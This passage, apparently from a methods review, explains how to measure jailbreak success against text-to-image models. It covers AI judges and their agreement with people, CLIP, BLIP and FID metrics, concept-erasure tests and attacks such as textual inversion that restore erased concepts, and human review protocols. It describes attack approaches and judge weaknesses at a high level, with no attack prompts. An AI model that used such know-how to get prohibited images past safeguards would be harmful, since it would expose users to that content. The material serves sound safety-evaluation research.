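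*Reading Between the Pixels* reports one of the higher agreement figures for an image judge. GPT-4o extracted the text drawn inside each picture, then decided whether the picture was harmful and relevant to the original request. Three volunteers who had not helped design the attack applied the same two criteria to a random subset of the images. GPT-4o agreed with their majority vote 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

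The paper does not give the size of the subset. The smallest sample that could produce 92.5% is 40 images, and with a sample that small, the true agreement could plausibly be from about 80% to 97%. The task is also unusual because once GPT-4o has extracted the text, it only has to read it. The result is weak evidence about how well GPT-4o would judge nudity or gore.

Wang and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 on four hosted services. Their attack builds up a prohibited image through a series of edits, and they ran 1,070 such sequences. Three annotators voted on each result. These are the success rates:

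| Service | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 51.8% | −3.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 64.6% | +2.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 31.6% | −0.9 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 25.1% | −2.5 points |

The judge ranked the services in the same order as the annotators and was never more than three points off. But its errors went in opposite directions for the two OpenAI services, so the gap between them grew from 7.5 points to 12.8.

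These are totals, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the annotators agreed on individual images. For GPT-4V, the published rates are consistent with agreement on 97% of cases or on fewer than 7%. Two raters who chose at random at these rates would agree about half the time.

The annotators also saw the requests, while GPT-4 judged each image without them. About four-fifths of the test sequences involved written slogans, whose meaning may depend on the request. The small differences in the table may therefore be the net result of larger errors in opposite directions.

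A vision-language model, like a classifier, can inflate the success rate if it both guides the attack and judges the images. *Reading Between the Pixels* describes an attack that uses a vision-language model to criticise each image and guide the next attempt. The researchers replaced this critic with several others, including GPT-4o, which was also the judge, and found negligible changes in the success rate. If using the same model as critic and judge had inflated the rate much, it should have risen with GPT-4o as the critic. However, the test covered only one generator, and the attack normally allowed at most two rounds of revision, which left little room to exploit the judge's mistakes.

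### What one agreement figure hides

Agreement counts misses and false alarms together, although they push the success rate in opposite directions. Suppose that people label 200 images harmful and 200 harmless, and the judge disagrees with them on 30. Agreement is then 92.5%, as in *Reading Between the Pixels*, whichever images the judge got wrong. Kappa is 0.85 in each of these cases too:

| The judge's 30 errors | ASR reported if the true rate is 20% | ASR reported if the true rate is 5% |
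|---|---|---|
| All misses | 17.0% | 4.3% |
| 15 misses and 15 false alarms | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| All false alarms | 32.0% | 19.3% |

The same published agreement is therefore consistent with either a slight underestimate or a nearly fourfold overestimate. The equal split in this example is realistic for that study. Its agreement of 92.5% and kappa of 0.85 imply chance agreement of about 50%, which suggests that roughly half the images in the subset were successes.

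The mix of harmful and harmless cases also affects how well a judge appears to perform. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* compares two text judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. The published rates imply that 38 responses were harmful and 62 were harmless:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
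| GPT-4 | 5 of 38 | 3 of 62 | 92% |
| Keyword matching | 5 of 38 | 33 of 62 | 62% |

The judges differ only in their false alarms. On the 38 harmful responses alone, they would both score 87%, and a researcher might choose keyword matching because it is cheaper. A validation sample therefore needs many harmless outputs as well as harmful ones.

An average can also hide a category in which the judge hardly works. Given only definitions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised 71.0% of risky images on average, but the rate ranged from 97.4% for explicit pornography to 2.4% for illegal trade. A study that validated this judge on pornography and then used it to score illegal trade would record almost no successes, even if the attack worked well.

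A judge can have high overall agreement with people and still be unreliable on one attack. Suppose that a judge agrees with people on 97% of images from older attacks but only 72% of images from a new one. If the new attack supplies a fifth of the validation sample, overall agreement is 92%, even though the judge is unreliable on the attack the paper is about. Researchers can make such differences visible by publishing the four counts (harmful and harmless images, flagged and not flagged) for each attack and each main category.

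### When the judge model changes

Many studies use a hosted model as the judge, and the company that runs it can update or withdraw it. If a study names a dated version, such as the gpt-4-0613 that *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* used, readers know which model was the judge, but they can repeat the scoring only while the company still offers that version.

*JailbreakBench* uses an open model, Llama-3-70B, as its judge, which anyone can download and keep. It compared six candidate judges on 200 prompts and responses and found Llama-3-70B comparable to GPT-4. It also bars submitted attacks and defences from using the judge, to prevent tuning against it.

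A newer or larger judge will not necessarily be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried their method with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the smallest recognised the most risky images:

| Qwen2.5-VL model | Category definition | Annotators' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 59.3% | 76.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.8% | 89.5% |

If half of a study's images were risky and neither judge produced false positives, the measured rate would be 45.9% with the smallest model and 38.3% with the middle one. A researcher who switched from one to the other between two attacks could mistake this difference for a difference between the attacks. The table compares models of different sizes rather than successive versions of one model, so it does not measure the effect of an update, but it shows that closely related models can differ widely as judges.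 GPT-4o's known error rates therefore cannot be assumed to apply to Qwen3.7-Plus, the newer judge in *InGuard*.

Researchers who expect to change judges should keep every image and run both judges on the same human-labelled sample while both are available. If the old judge is no longer available, they need to rescore the stored images from earlier attacks with the new judge before comparing them with images from new attacks.

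## Checking that the image shows the prohibited concept

A judge can apply a policy correctly without settling whether an attack produced what the attacker asked for. Suppose that the original prompt asks for two men having a fist fight in a bar, on a service that prohibits both violence and weapons. Two outputs could mislead a study:

- The picture shows a man pointing a pistol in an empty street. It breaks the policy, but it is not the fight.
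- The picture shows the bar and the two men, who are shaking hands. It looks very like the request, but the fight is missing.

An unsafe-image classifier would probably flag the pistol, and a measure of resemblance would probably give the handshake a high score. A study that used only one of these checks could count a failed jailbreak as a success.

Both errors can arise in real tests. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to check images and told it to count references to political figures and famous people as unsafe, along with other content. A plain portrait of a politician could therefore count as a success for a prompt that asked for gore. Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite problem in PixArt, an open image model. When they asked it for explicit content, the images were often less explicit than requested. The researchers infer that PixArt's developers had suppressed pornography within the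 model.

Researchers call this kind of mismatch semantic drift. *From Explicit-to-Implicit* (2026) uses the term both when the attack prompt loses the meaning of the original and when the image does not show the intended scene.

### Which prompt to compare the image with

Only comparing the image with the original prompt tests whether the attack achieved its goal. If an attack rewrites a prompt for a bar fight as "two friends meeting in a bar", a picture of the friends matches the rewritten prompt almost perfectly, but the attack has failed because the picture shows no fight.

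Comparing the image with both the original prompt and the attack prompt can help explain a failure. If the image matches the attack prompt but not the original, the rewriting lost the original meaning. If it matches neither, the generator probably drew the scene badly or suppressed part of it.

*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both comparisons. Its attack first rejects images that are too far from the original prompt. A later stage adds something to the finished attack prompt, then compares the image with the attack prompt to see how much the addition has changed the picture. This is a sensible use of the attack prompt, but a high score is not evidence that the image still shows what the original prompt requested.

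Even when a paper compares images with the right prompt, it may not count the result toward the success rate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports how similar images are to the original prompts, but its attack success rate (ASR) requires only that the prompt passes the filter and the image is unsafe. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the successful attacks also produced an image similar to the original prompt.

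These are the common measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | The image and a prompt | A missing detail in an image that otherwise fits |
| BLIP score | The image and a prompt, using a different model | The same |
| FID | One set of images and another set | Whether any single image is right |
| Yes-or-no question | The image and whatever the question names | Anything the question leaves out |
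| Object classifier | The image and a fixed list of objects | Concepts not on the list, and what the objects are doing |
| Face matching | A face in the image and known faces | What the person is doing |
| Character recognition | The image and a list of characters | The difference between a character and a lookalike |

The first two and the yes-or-no question can use either prompt, so a study has to state which one it used. Classifiers and matchers check for a label, which researchers should take from the original prompt. FID doesn't use a prompt.

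### What a CLIP score measures

The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, CLIP's lists of numbers for the image and the text. Writing I for the image's embedding and T for the text's, the formula is:

CLIP score = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. *CollageAttack* (2026) uses this formula and cautions that a higher score means closer alignment, not greater harm.

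A cosine can run from −1 to 1, but the averages in jailbreak studies fall in a much narrower range. When Jiang and colleagues tested attacks on two altered models, every average lay between 0.186 and 0.260. One of the models, SafeGen, is designed to return a mosaic in response to an unsafe prompt. Its images for the unaltered prompts still averaged between 0.224 and 0.251, not far below the cut-off of 0.26 that the researchers used to select successful prompts for training. (Some papers multiply the score by 100, so 0.26 becomes 26.)

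CLIP is weak on the details that often decide whether an image is prohibited. *When Cultures Meet* (2025), a study of images that combine different cultures, states that the CLIP score is largely insensitive to word order and negation, and that it can be high when the right objects appear in the wrong arrangement. A picture of a policeman hitting a protester and one of a protester hitting a policeman might therefore score about the same against either description.

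One distinctive feature can also dominate the score. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) found very high scores for images that matched a specific term in the caption, such as "zebra" or "superman", even when the caption had an obvious error, such as "cookie" in place of "child". In the bar example, the bar and the two men could contribute most of the score, so the missing fight might lower it only slightly.

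Distances between texts in CLIP can also be counterintuitive. *CRCE* (2025) measured a distance of 0.419 between "dog" and "cat", but 0.539 between "dog" and "guide dog". A picture of the wrong animal could therefore score nearly as well as a picture of the right one.

### Whether CLIP scores agree with people

Researchers disagree about how closely CLIP scores follow human judgement. *DETONATE* (2025), a benchmark for hateful images, describes the two as highly correlated. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) compared CLIP scores with experts' ratings of illustrations of simplified texts. It found a correlation of only 0.17, even after adjusting for differences in how each expert used the scale, which means the scores account for about 3% of the variation in the ratings.

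Both could be right about different sets of images. If many images in a set are unrelated to their captions, CLIP can separate them from the rest, and the correlation will be high. If every image is roughly on topic, the images differ only in details, which CLIP judges poorly. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* supports this explanation. It divided images into five groups by human alignment rating and found that CLIP scores correlated poorly with the ratings within the highly rated groups. Images from a jailbreak test are often close to the request with one part in doubt, so the lower correlation is probably the better guide.

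*PiCo* (2025) tested six ways of generating images from prompts that assign particular attributes to particular objects. Their average CLIP scores ranged only from 16.22 to 16.35, which the paper takes as a sign that the metric is unreliable. This is weak evidence alone, because the methods could also have been about equally good. The paper relied mainly on human comparisons, which are safer when a metric barely separates the methods.

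A natural way to check CLIP is to sort images into bands by score and have people judge the images in each band. Suppose that 200 images fall into four bands of 50, with these results:

| CLIP band | Images that people say match | Images that do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 (20%) | 40 |
| Second | 20 (40%) | 30 |
| Third | 30 (60%) | 20 |
| Highest | 40 (80%) | 10 |

The match rate rises steadily from band to band, so a large difference between two attacks' average scores would probably reflect a real difference in how well their images match. But if a study counted the top two bands as successes, 30 of those 100 images would be false successes, and 30 matching images in the bottom two bands would be false failures. The score would misclassify 60 of the 200 images. The measured success rate would still equal the true rate of 50%, because the two kinds of error are equal in number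 here, but they might not be for another attack's images.

### BLIP scores and FID

BLIP is another model trained on images and text, and its alignment score serves much the same purpose as CLIP's. Jin and colleagues reported it for five attacks on seven generators, and all 35 averages lay between 4.73 and 5.50. On HunyuanDiT, Ring-A-Bell had the highest BLIP score of the five attacks but the lowest share of images that GPT-4o labeled a match, 6.67%. MMA had a lower BLIP score but the highest share, 60.00%. Ring-A-Bell's figures there are unreliable because only about three of its prompts got through, but MMA also had a lower BLIP score and a higher match rate than SneakyPrompt on all seven generators. At least one of the two measures must therefore be a poor guide to which attack stays closer to the request.

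FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers, and researchers calculate the mean (m) and the covariance (C), which describes how the numbers vary together, for each set:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first term is the distance between the averages. The second measures how differently the two sets vary (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

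The FID formula does not compare images with their prompts. If a researcher took 100 images that all matched their prompts and reassigned each to a different prompt, every image might be a mismatch, but the FID would not change.

FID can improve while a model gets worse at its task. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, measured FID against ordinary photographs. After an erasure method called ESD removed an art style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average FID improved from 111.10 to 86.44, but the share of images that correctly showed other art styles fell from 67.5% to 31.3%. FID may have improved because the altered model produced fewer paintings, which would bring its output closer to the photographs.

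Jiang and colleagues used FID differently, comparing images that passed the safeguards with images that the unguarded model generated from the same prompts. This measures how much the successful images as a group resemble unguarded output, but it leaves out blocked prompts, so an attack that got 10 of 100 prompts through could have a better FID than one that got 90 through.

### Asking about the prohibited part

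A vision-language model can check for the missing detail if the question names it. In the bar example, a researcher might ask whether the picture shows a bar, whether it shows two men, and whether one man is hitting the other. The handshake picture would meet two of these three criteria, so a study that counted any average above half as a match would record a success. To count as a success, a picture therefore has to show one man hitting the other, regardless of how it scores on the other questions.

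Asking a model a single question about the whole prompt has a similar weakness, because the model may answer "yes" to a picture that is only mostly right. VQAScore, which *PiCo* reports alongside CLIP, uses the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the text describes. It separated the six methods more clearly than CLIP did, with scores from 0.42 to 0.50, but *PiCo* warns that neither metric is reliable for its task.

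An object classifier avoids the problem of wording, but only for the objects it was trained to recognize. A classifier trained on everyday objects can detect a knife, but it usually cannot distinguish threatening someone with the knife from slicing bread.

### Named people and characters

For a request about a real person, the image has to show that person recognisably. Wei and colleagues used a detector trained on the faces of 2,300 celebrities. It cannot recognise anyone else, such as a private individual or a local politician.

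*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) instead used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to name the person in each picture. This removes the need for a fixed list, but the model has to recognize the face, and it might infer the name from other clues, such as a football shirt or a podium. Some models also refuse to identify real people. A face-matching system that compares the output with reference photographs can cover people whom neither tool recognizes, although researchers have to choose how close a match must be.

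Researchers can estimate the rate of false matches by replacing only the person's name in the prompt with a generic description, such as "a politician", and counting how often the matcher still reports that person.

The person's identity is usually only half of the target concept. If a prompt asks for a named politician being arrested, neither a smiling portrait of the politician nor a picture of a stranger in handcuffs shows the whole concept. If 60% of a study's images show the right person and 50% show an arrest, the share that shows both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so the study needs to record both the person and the arrest for every image.

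Fictional characters are also hard to check because many share generic features. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses CLIP to choose the best of 200 candidate labels for its images of characters and objects. Because CLIP must choose one, it might label any moustached plumber in a red cap as Nintendo's Mario if no other label fits better. Adding generic labels, such as "a plumber", would let it reject lookalikes. Someone who knows the character should still check the doubtful cases, since it can be hard to decide what counts as a copy.

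### Requiring harm and a match together

In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three representative attacks on more than 200 image models published on Hugging Face. They found that success rates based only on a detector substantially overestimate practical risk, because some flagged images have drifted from the request and others have visible defects. Their proposed measure, Advanced ASR, is meant to capture unsafe images that are also semantically valid and visually plausible. Under this measure, many models remained somewhat safe even without added safeguards, but others were high-risk, including some that had seemed harmless.

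When Yang and colleagues required a CLIP score of at least 0.26 as well as an unsafe image, the success rate of one attack, MIND, fell from 80.00% to 74.74% in one test (from 76 to 71 of 95 prompts) and from 55.79% to 47.37% in another (from 53 to 45). MIND's search already looks for images that resemble the original prompt, so the success rate of an attack without that feature would probably fall further. CLIP's weaknesses apply here too, so some of the 71 and 45 remaining images could still lack the requested act.

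A study that counts an image as a success only if it meets several conditions has to check all of them on each image, because an image can fail more than one. Suppose a detector flags the images from 400 of 1,000 attack prompts, with one image per prompt. Of those 400 images, 100 show the wrong scene and 60 are badly damaged, but 20 have both problems. The study should therefore remove 140 images, not 160, which lowers the success rate from 40% to 26%.

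A developer who wants to know how much prohibited material reaches users should count off-topic images, which the stricter rate excludes. If an attacker asks for a bar fight and the model draws a man with a pistol, the attack has failed, but the service has still shown a user a prohibited image. Excluding damaged images also makes a model that draws badly look safer. Publishing the detector-only rate alongside the stricter one lets readers see both how much prohibited material reaches users and how often attackers get what they wanted.

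### Detecting a concept that a model should no longer draw

A test of concept erasure depends on detecting the erased concept in the altered model's output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which N is the number of prompts:

Erasure success rate = (number of images in which a classifier finds the erased concept) / N

Despite the name, a lower value is better, because the survey's formula counts images in which erasure failed. Wei and colleagues count images in which it succeeded, so 10% under the survey's formula corresponds to 90% under theirs.

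The detector has to work on the altered model's images, which may look quite different from ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues tested three detectors on images that people had labelled. They used four objects and three erasure methods:

| Detector | Accuracy on the unaltered model | Average accuracy on the erased models |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder (object classifier) | 97.0% | 67.8% |
| ShareGPT4V (writes a description of the image) | 100% | 36.8% |
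| CLIP with a cut-off of 0.265 | 96.5% | 50.7% |

Testing the detectors only on the unaltered model would have led to choosing ShareGPT4V, which was the least accurate on erased models. Wei and colleagues chose ML-Decoder for objects, but it was 67.8% accurate, so its errors could still considerably raise or lower the erasure scores.

*TILDE* (2026) argues for vision-language models instead, because a classifier limits the test to concepts it already knows and can fail on images in which a person or a vision-language model clearly recognises the concept. The poor result for ShareGPT4V does not necessarily contradict this, because a model asked to describe a picture may leave out a small object that it would find if asked about it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) keeps NudeNet for nudity but adds a vision-language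 judge because of NudeNet's possible biases and false positives.

*TILDE* also reports CLIP scores. When the judge confirms that the target concept is gone, the paper treats a high score as a good sign because it suggests that the rest of the scene has survived. The developer of an erasure method wants this result, but an attacker would count it as a failure despite the high CLIP score.

### Checking that the unaltered model can draw it

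If the original model never drew the concept from a prompt, the concept's absence after erasure is not evidence that the erasure worked. Wei and colleagues tested prompts that named a concept and prompts that only described it. The "still drawn" column below, calculated from their results for MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, is the share of images showing the concept after erasure divided by the share before.

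| Prompt | Concept found before erasure | Found after MACE | Still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, named | 94.3% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Object, short description | 70.7% | 23.6% | 33% |
| Celebrity, named | 89.7% | 2.7% | 3% |
| Celebrity, short description | 4.0% | 2.1% | 53% |
| Logo, named | 42.7% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Logo, short description | 20.0% | 13.1% | 66% |

For celebrity descriptions, MACE had an erasure score of 97.9%, only slightly above the unaltered model's 96.0%. Wei and colleagues explain that the unaltered model could not draw the right person from a description alone. They had removed celebrities whom it could not draw reliably, but not the descriptions that did not work for the remaining ones.

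Comparing objects with logos is also misleading without the baseline. For short descriptions, two-thirds of the logo detections remained after erasure with MACE, compared with a third of the object detections, yet MACE scored higher on logos (86.9%) than on objects (76.4%).

Wei and colleagues asked four people to match 94 of the descriptions to the right concept from five options. They were correct 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones. This shows that people can understand the prompts, but not that the model can draw what they describe. Running the prompts through an unaltered model first checks this directly, and *InGuard* did so with five current models. Between 21.60% and 94.00% of the images from its risky prompts showed a risk, depending on the category and model. For harmless prompts the share was never above 3.20%, so the judge was not flagging everything.

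### Scoring an attack on an erased model

An attack on an erased model needs two reference points, the detection rate for the erased model without the attack and the rate for the unaltered model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested ten objects and three art styles. One of their attacks, textual inversion, searches for the numerical text input that best brings a concept back, and requires access to the model itself. They scored the images with classifiers and by CLIP similarity to the concept's name:

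| Erasure method | CLIP, no attack | Classifier, no attack | CLIP, attack | Classifier, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 0.6% | 22.7 | 0.6% |
| Task vector | 23.1 | 2.2% | 25.1 | 6.2% |
| UCE | 22.4 | 4.4% | 30.7 | 71.2% |
| ESD-u | 20.9 | 1.0% | 28.0 | 31.8% |

In a related test, the classifiers recognised the concept in 78.0% of the unaltered model's images. The attack on UCE therefore reversed (71.2 − 4.4) / (78.0 − 4.4), or about 91%, of the drop in recognition that erasure had caused. For ESD-u, the same calculation gives 40%.

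The attack brought the concept back under UCE according to both measures. Without an attack, the two measures rank the erasure methods differently. Gradient ascent has the highest CLIP score of the four, which suggests the weakest erasure, but also the lowest classifier rate, which suggests the strongest. Lu and colleagues found that gradient ascent often replaces an erased concept with the same alternative each time. If that alternative is similar to the erased concept, such as a wolf in place of a dog, the image could get a high CLIP score even though the classifier correctly detects no dog.

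A low detection rate can also come from general damage to the model. After gradient ascent, the classifiers recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of images, compared with 75.0% after UCE. The gradient-ascent model may therefore resist attacks partly because it draws everything less well. For this reason, erasure studies also test concepts that should have survived.

Evaluators should run the detector only on what the altered model generated. In another test, Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture of the erased concept and had the model fill the gap. They calculated CLIP scores inside the gap but ran the classifier on the whole picture. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% of the gradient-ascent images, although the model had filled in little or nothing meaningful, probably because the visible part of the original picture was enough.

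### Partial and stylised depictions

After a model has been modified to erase a concept, its images often still partly show it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two older methods, UCE and ESD, left a partial facial resemblance when used to erase a celebrity. If 10 of 100 images show the person clearly and another 30 show a partial likeness, the detection rate is 10% if only clear likenesses count and 40% if partial ones count too.

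A classifier may not be enough to decide such cases. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) shows images that get similar classifier predictions although people see different amounts of the concept in them. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) had both people and GPT-5 rate, on the same scale, how far an attack had restored a concept. Across seven categories, including nudity, artistic style and celebrities, the two sets of ratings followed a consistent trend. That supports using GPT-5 to compare attacks, but its ratings could still differ from people's on individual images.

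The right rule for counting partial and stylised images depends on why the developer erased the concept. A recognisable caricature should count as a failure if the purpose was to protect someone's likeness, but it matters much less if the purpose was to prevent fake news photographs. Researchers can write the rule before the test, with example images for "absent", "partial" and "clear". They can also publish the count for each level so that readers who prefer a different rule can recalculate the rate.

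## Human review

Researchers usually check an automatic judge against human labels, and some studies rely on human labels alone. But people also make mistakes and disagree about what is harmful, so a good protocol reduces the mistakes and records the disagreements.

### A review protocol

1. Write down what counts as harmful in each category, with examples of images just on either side of the line.
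2. Mix the images from all attacks and systems in random order, and hide where each one came from and what the automatic judge decided.
3. Have at least two people label each image without seeing each other's answers.
4. Decide in advance how to settle ties and disagreements.
5. Let reviewers answer "cannot tell", and count those answers separately.
6. Include a random sample of the images that the judge passed as safe, as well as the images it flagged.

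Hiding the source of each image matters most when researchers review the results of their own attack, because they may be more willing to count its borderline images as successes.

The written policy has to say how severe an image must be. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight people rate 1,500 images from open models as showing no, mild, moderate or extreme harm. The guidelines described each level for each category, and told reviewers to consider both how graphic an image was and whether it seemed to promote the harm. The main results count mild images as unsafe. Their published ratings also give the rates with a stricter line:

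| What the prompts asked for | Mild or worse | Moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% |

The stricter threshold removes about a quarter of the successes for stereotypes but less than a twentieth of those for gore. Reviewers who are asked only "Is this harmful?" each have to decide where to set that threshold.

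Qu and colleagues had two people label each image and brought in a third only when they differed. With two possible labels, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three people on every image, but with fewer labels to collect. However, when the first two agree, nobody finds out whether the third would have disagreed. Jin and colleagues used five annotators and accepted any label that at least three chose. If no label had three votes, the five discussed the image until they agreed. Discussion can clear up a misunderstanding, but a confident person can also sway the others, so researchers should save the original votes.

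How a study counts "cannot tell" answers can change a comparison. Qu and colleagues set aside 2,786 of their 12,932 images because annotators could not call them safe or unsafe, for example because they were blurred or contained unreadable text. These made up 28.5% of the generated images but only 13.0% of the images from the web. With them in the denominator, 31.1% of the generated images and 31.5% of the web images are unsafe, but leaving them out raises the figures to 43.6% and 36.2%.

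Some studies also test the reviewers. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Fourteen professional raters checked the entries, and one item in ten was a test item with an expected answer. The raters matched that answer 92% of the time for images and 82% for prompts. One rater scored below 75% on the prompts, but the organisers kept the rater's labels because they seemed careful and had answered "unsure" more often than the others. Test items are good at exposing carelessness, but when the expected answers are contested, they can also exclude raters who honestly disagree.

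### Looking for missed successes

As with the human-verified ASR, reviewers who check only the flagged images cannot find successes that the judge missed. They can estimate the number of missed successes by checking a random sample of the unflagged images.

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 images as harmful and reviewers confirm 180 of them, for a rate of 18%. The reviewers then check a random sample of 100 of the 800 unflagged images and find five that are harmful. This suggests that the judge missed about 40 harmful images and that the true rate is nearer 22%. The estimate is rough because it rests on five images, but the reviewers could not have made it by checking only flagged images.

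The sample has to be random. Reviewers who looked only at images that the judge had nearly flagged would probably find more misses, but they could not use that result to estimate the number of misses among all 800. A study that compares attacks also needs a separate sample for each attack.

### How far people agree

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. It was 0.47 for the labels in the comparison by Qu and colleagues, and similar for web images (0.49) and generated ones (0.46). The annotators were three of the paper's authors, who had all read the same definitions, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

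If the individual labels had the same mix as the final ones, a kappa of 0.47 means two annotators agreed on about 66% of the images, and the third would have had to settle the other 4,300 or so.

Annotators' mistakes can distort a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose every image is either safe or unsafe, and each annotator labels it correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators would agree on 68% of images (0.8² + 0.2²), and the majority of three would be right on 89.6%. Measured against those majority labels, a perfect judge would seem to be wrong on about one image in ten. When a study reports that a judge is "90% accurate", it usually means that the judge matched the annotators' final labels 90% of the time, and some of the remaining 10% may be the annotators' mistakes.

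Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 for both violence and sexual content, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. All five are above 0.47, perhaps because the reviewers rated each kind of harm separately, or because the images came from either ordinary news captions or deliberately extreme rewrites of them, which would leave fewer borderline cases. All eight reviewers had a Greek cultural background. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that explicit content is clear enough for this not to matter much. That is reasonable for nudity and gore, but less so for stereotypes, which reviewers from another culture might rate differently while agreeing just as well among themselves.

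Kappa should be reported alongside raw agreement. Leng and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 89.6% of images when looking for damage, with a kappa of 0.72. For gender bias, they agreed on 95.6%, so they disagreed less than half as often, yet kappa was only 0.78. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced 80% agreement on gender bias and 63% on damage.

### Mistakes or different views of harm

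Disagreement between reviewers has two common interpretations. One is that the image has a correct label and some reviewers get it wrong, so more votes will bring the result closer to that label. The other is that reviewers see the image correctly but differ about whether it is harmful, so a majority vote discards the minority's view.

A majority vote can miss a harm that few people recognise. Suppose that one person in ten knows that a symbol in an image is a threat against their community. On a panel of five people chosen at random, there is a 41% chance that at least one person knows this, but only a 0.9% chance that at least three do. A majority vote would therefore almost always pass the image, and a larger panel would pass it even more often.

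The results of *Adversarial Nibbler* show how much can depend on the voting rule. The participants submitted about 1,500 images and said what was wrong with each, and five of the professional raters then labelled every image. Some images have more than one label:

| Type of harm | Participants | At least 1 rater | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
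| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for sexual images, but a majority vote reduces 407 reports of stereotypes to three. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds and experiences explain the gap, and they acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. But the participants were competing for points and had written the prompts themselves, so they may also have seen bias where a neutral observer would not.

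Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of background more directly in *Whose View of Safety*. They took 1,000 prompts and images from the competition and recruited 637 people online, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images, with their prompts, on a five-point scale of harm. Overall agreement, on a scale like kappa's, was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed.

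The groups differed slightly. When a woman and a man rated the same image, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 between Black and White raters, and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest age groups. All three gaps were smaller when people rated how harmful others would find the image.

Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Among Black raters aged 18 to 27 the ratio was about 1.4, but for most groups it was close to 1, and East Asian raters aged 44 and over agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, so a panel with the right demographic mix can still miss much of it.

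The smaller differences between groups can still change verdicts. In a simulation, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, the Black, South Asian and Latinx groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other raters would have passed. The share would probably be smaller on a less contested set of images.

Ratings of a single image are poor evidence of how groups differ. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image made from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Latinx men from Generation Z rated it mostly harmless, while those from Generation X rated it completely harmful. Another image in the same paper had only 25 raters, so each of these groups may have been one person. In the data from Rastogi and colleagues, each group supplied an average of about one rating per image.

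Despite their training, the trained raters from the competition missed many of the bias images that the diverse raters called unsafe, and fewer of the sexual and violent ones. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports the same pattern for bias, but experts also called some violent images unsafe that diverse raters called safe, so the experts were not simply more lenient. The comparison by Rastogi and colleagues has two weaknesses. They used the higher of the two scores that each diverse rater gave (harm to self and harm to others), which makes harm easier to find. They also had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

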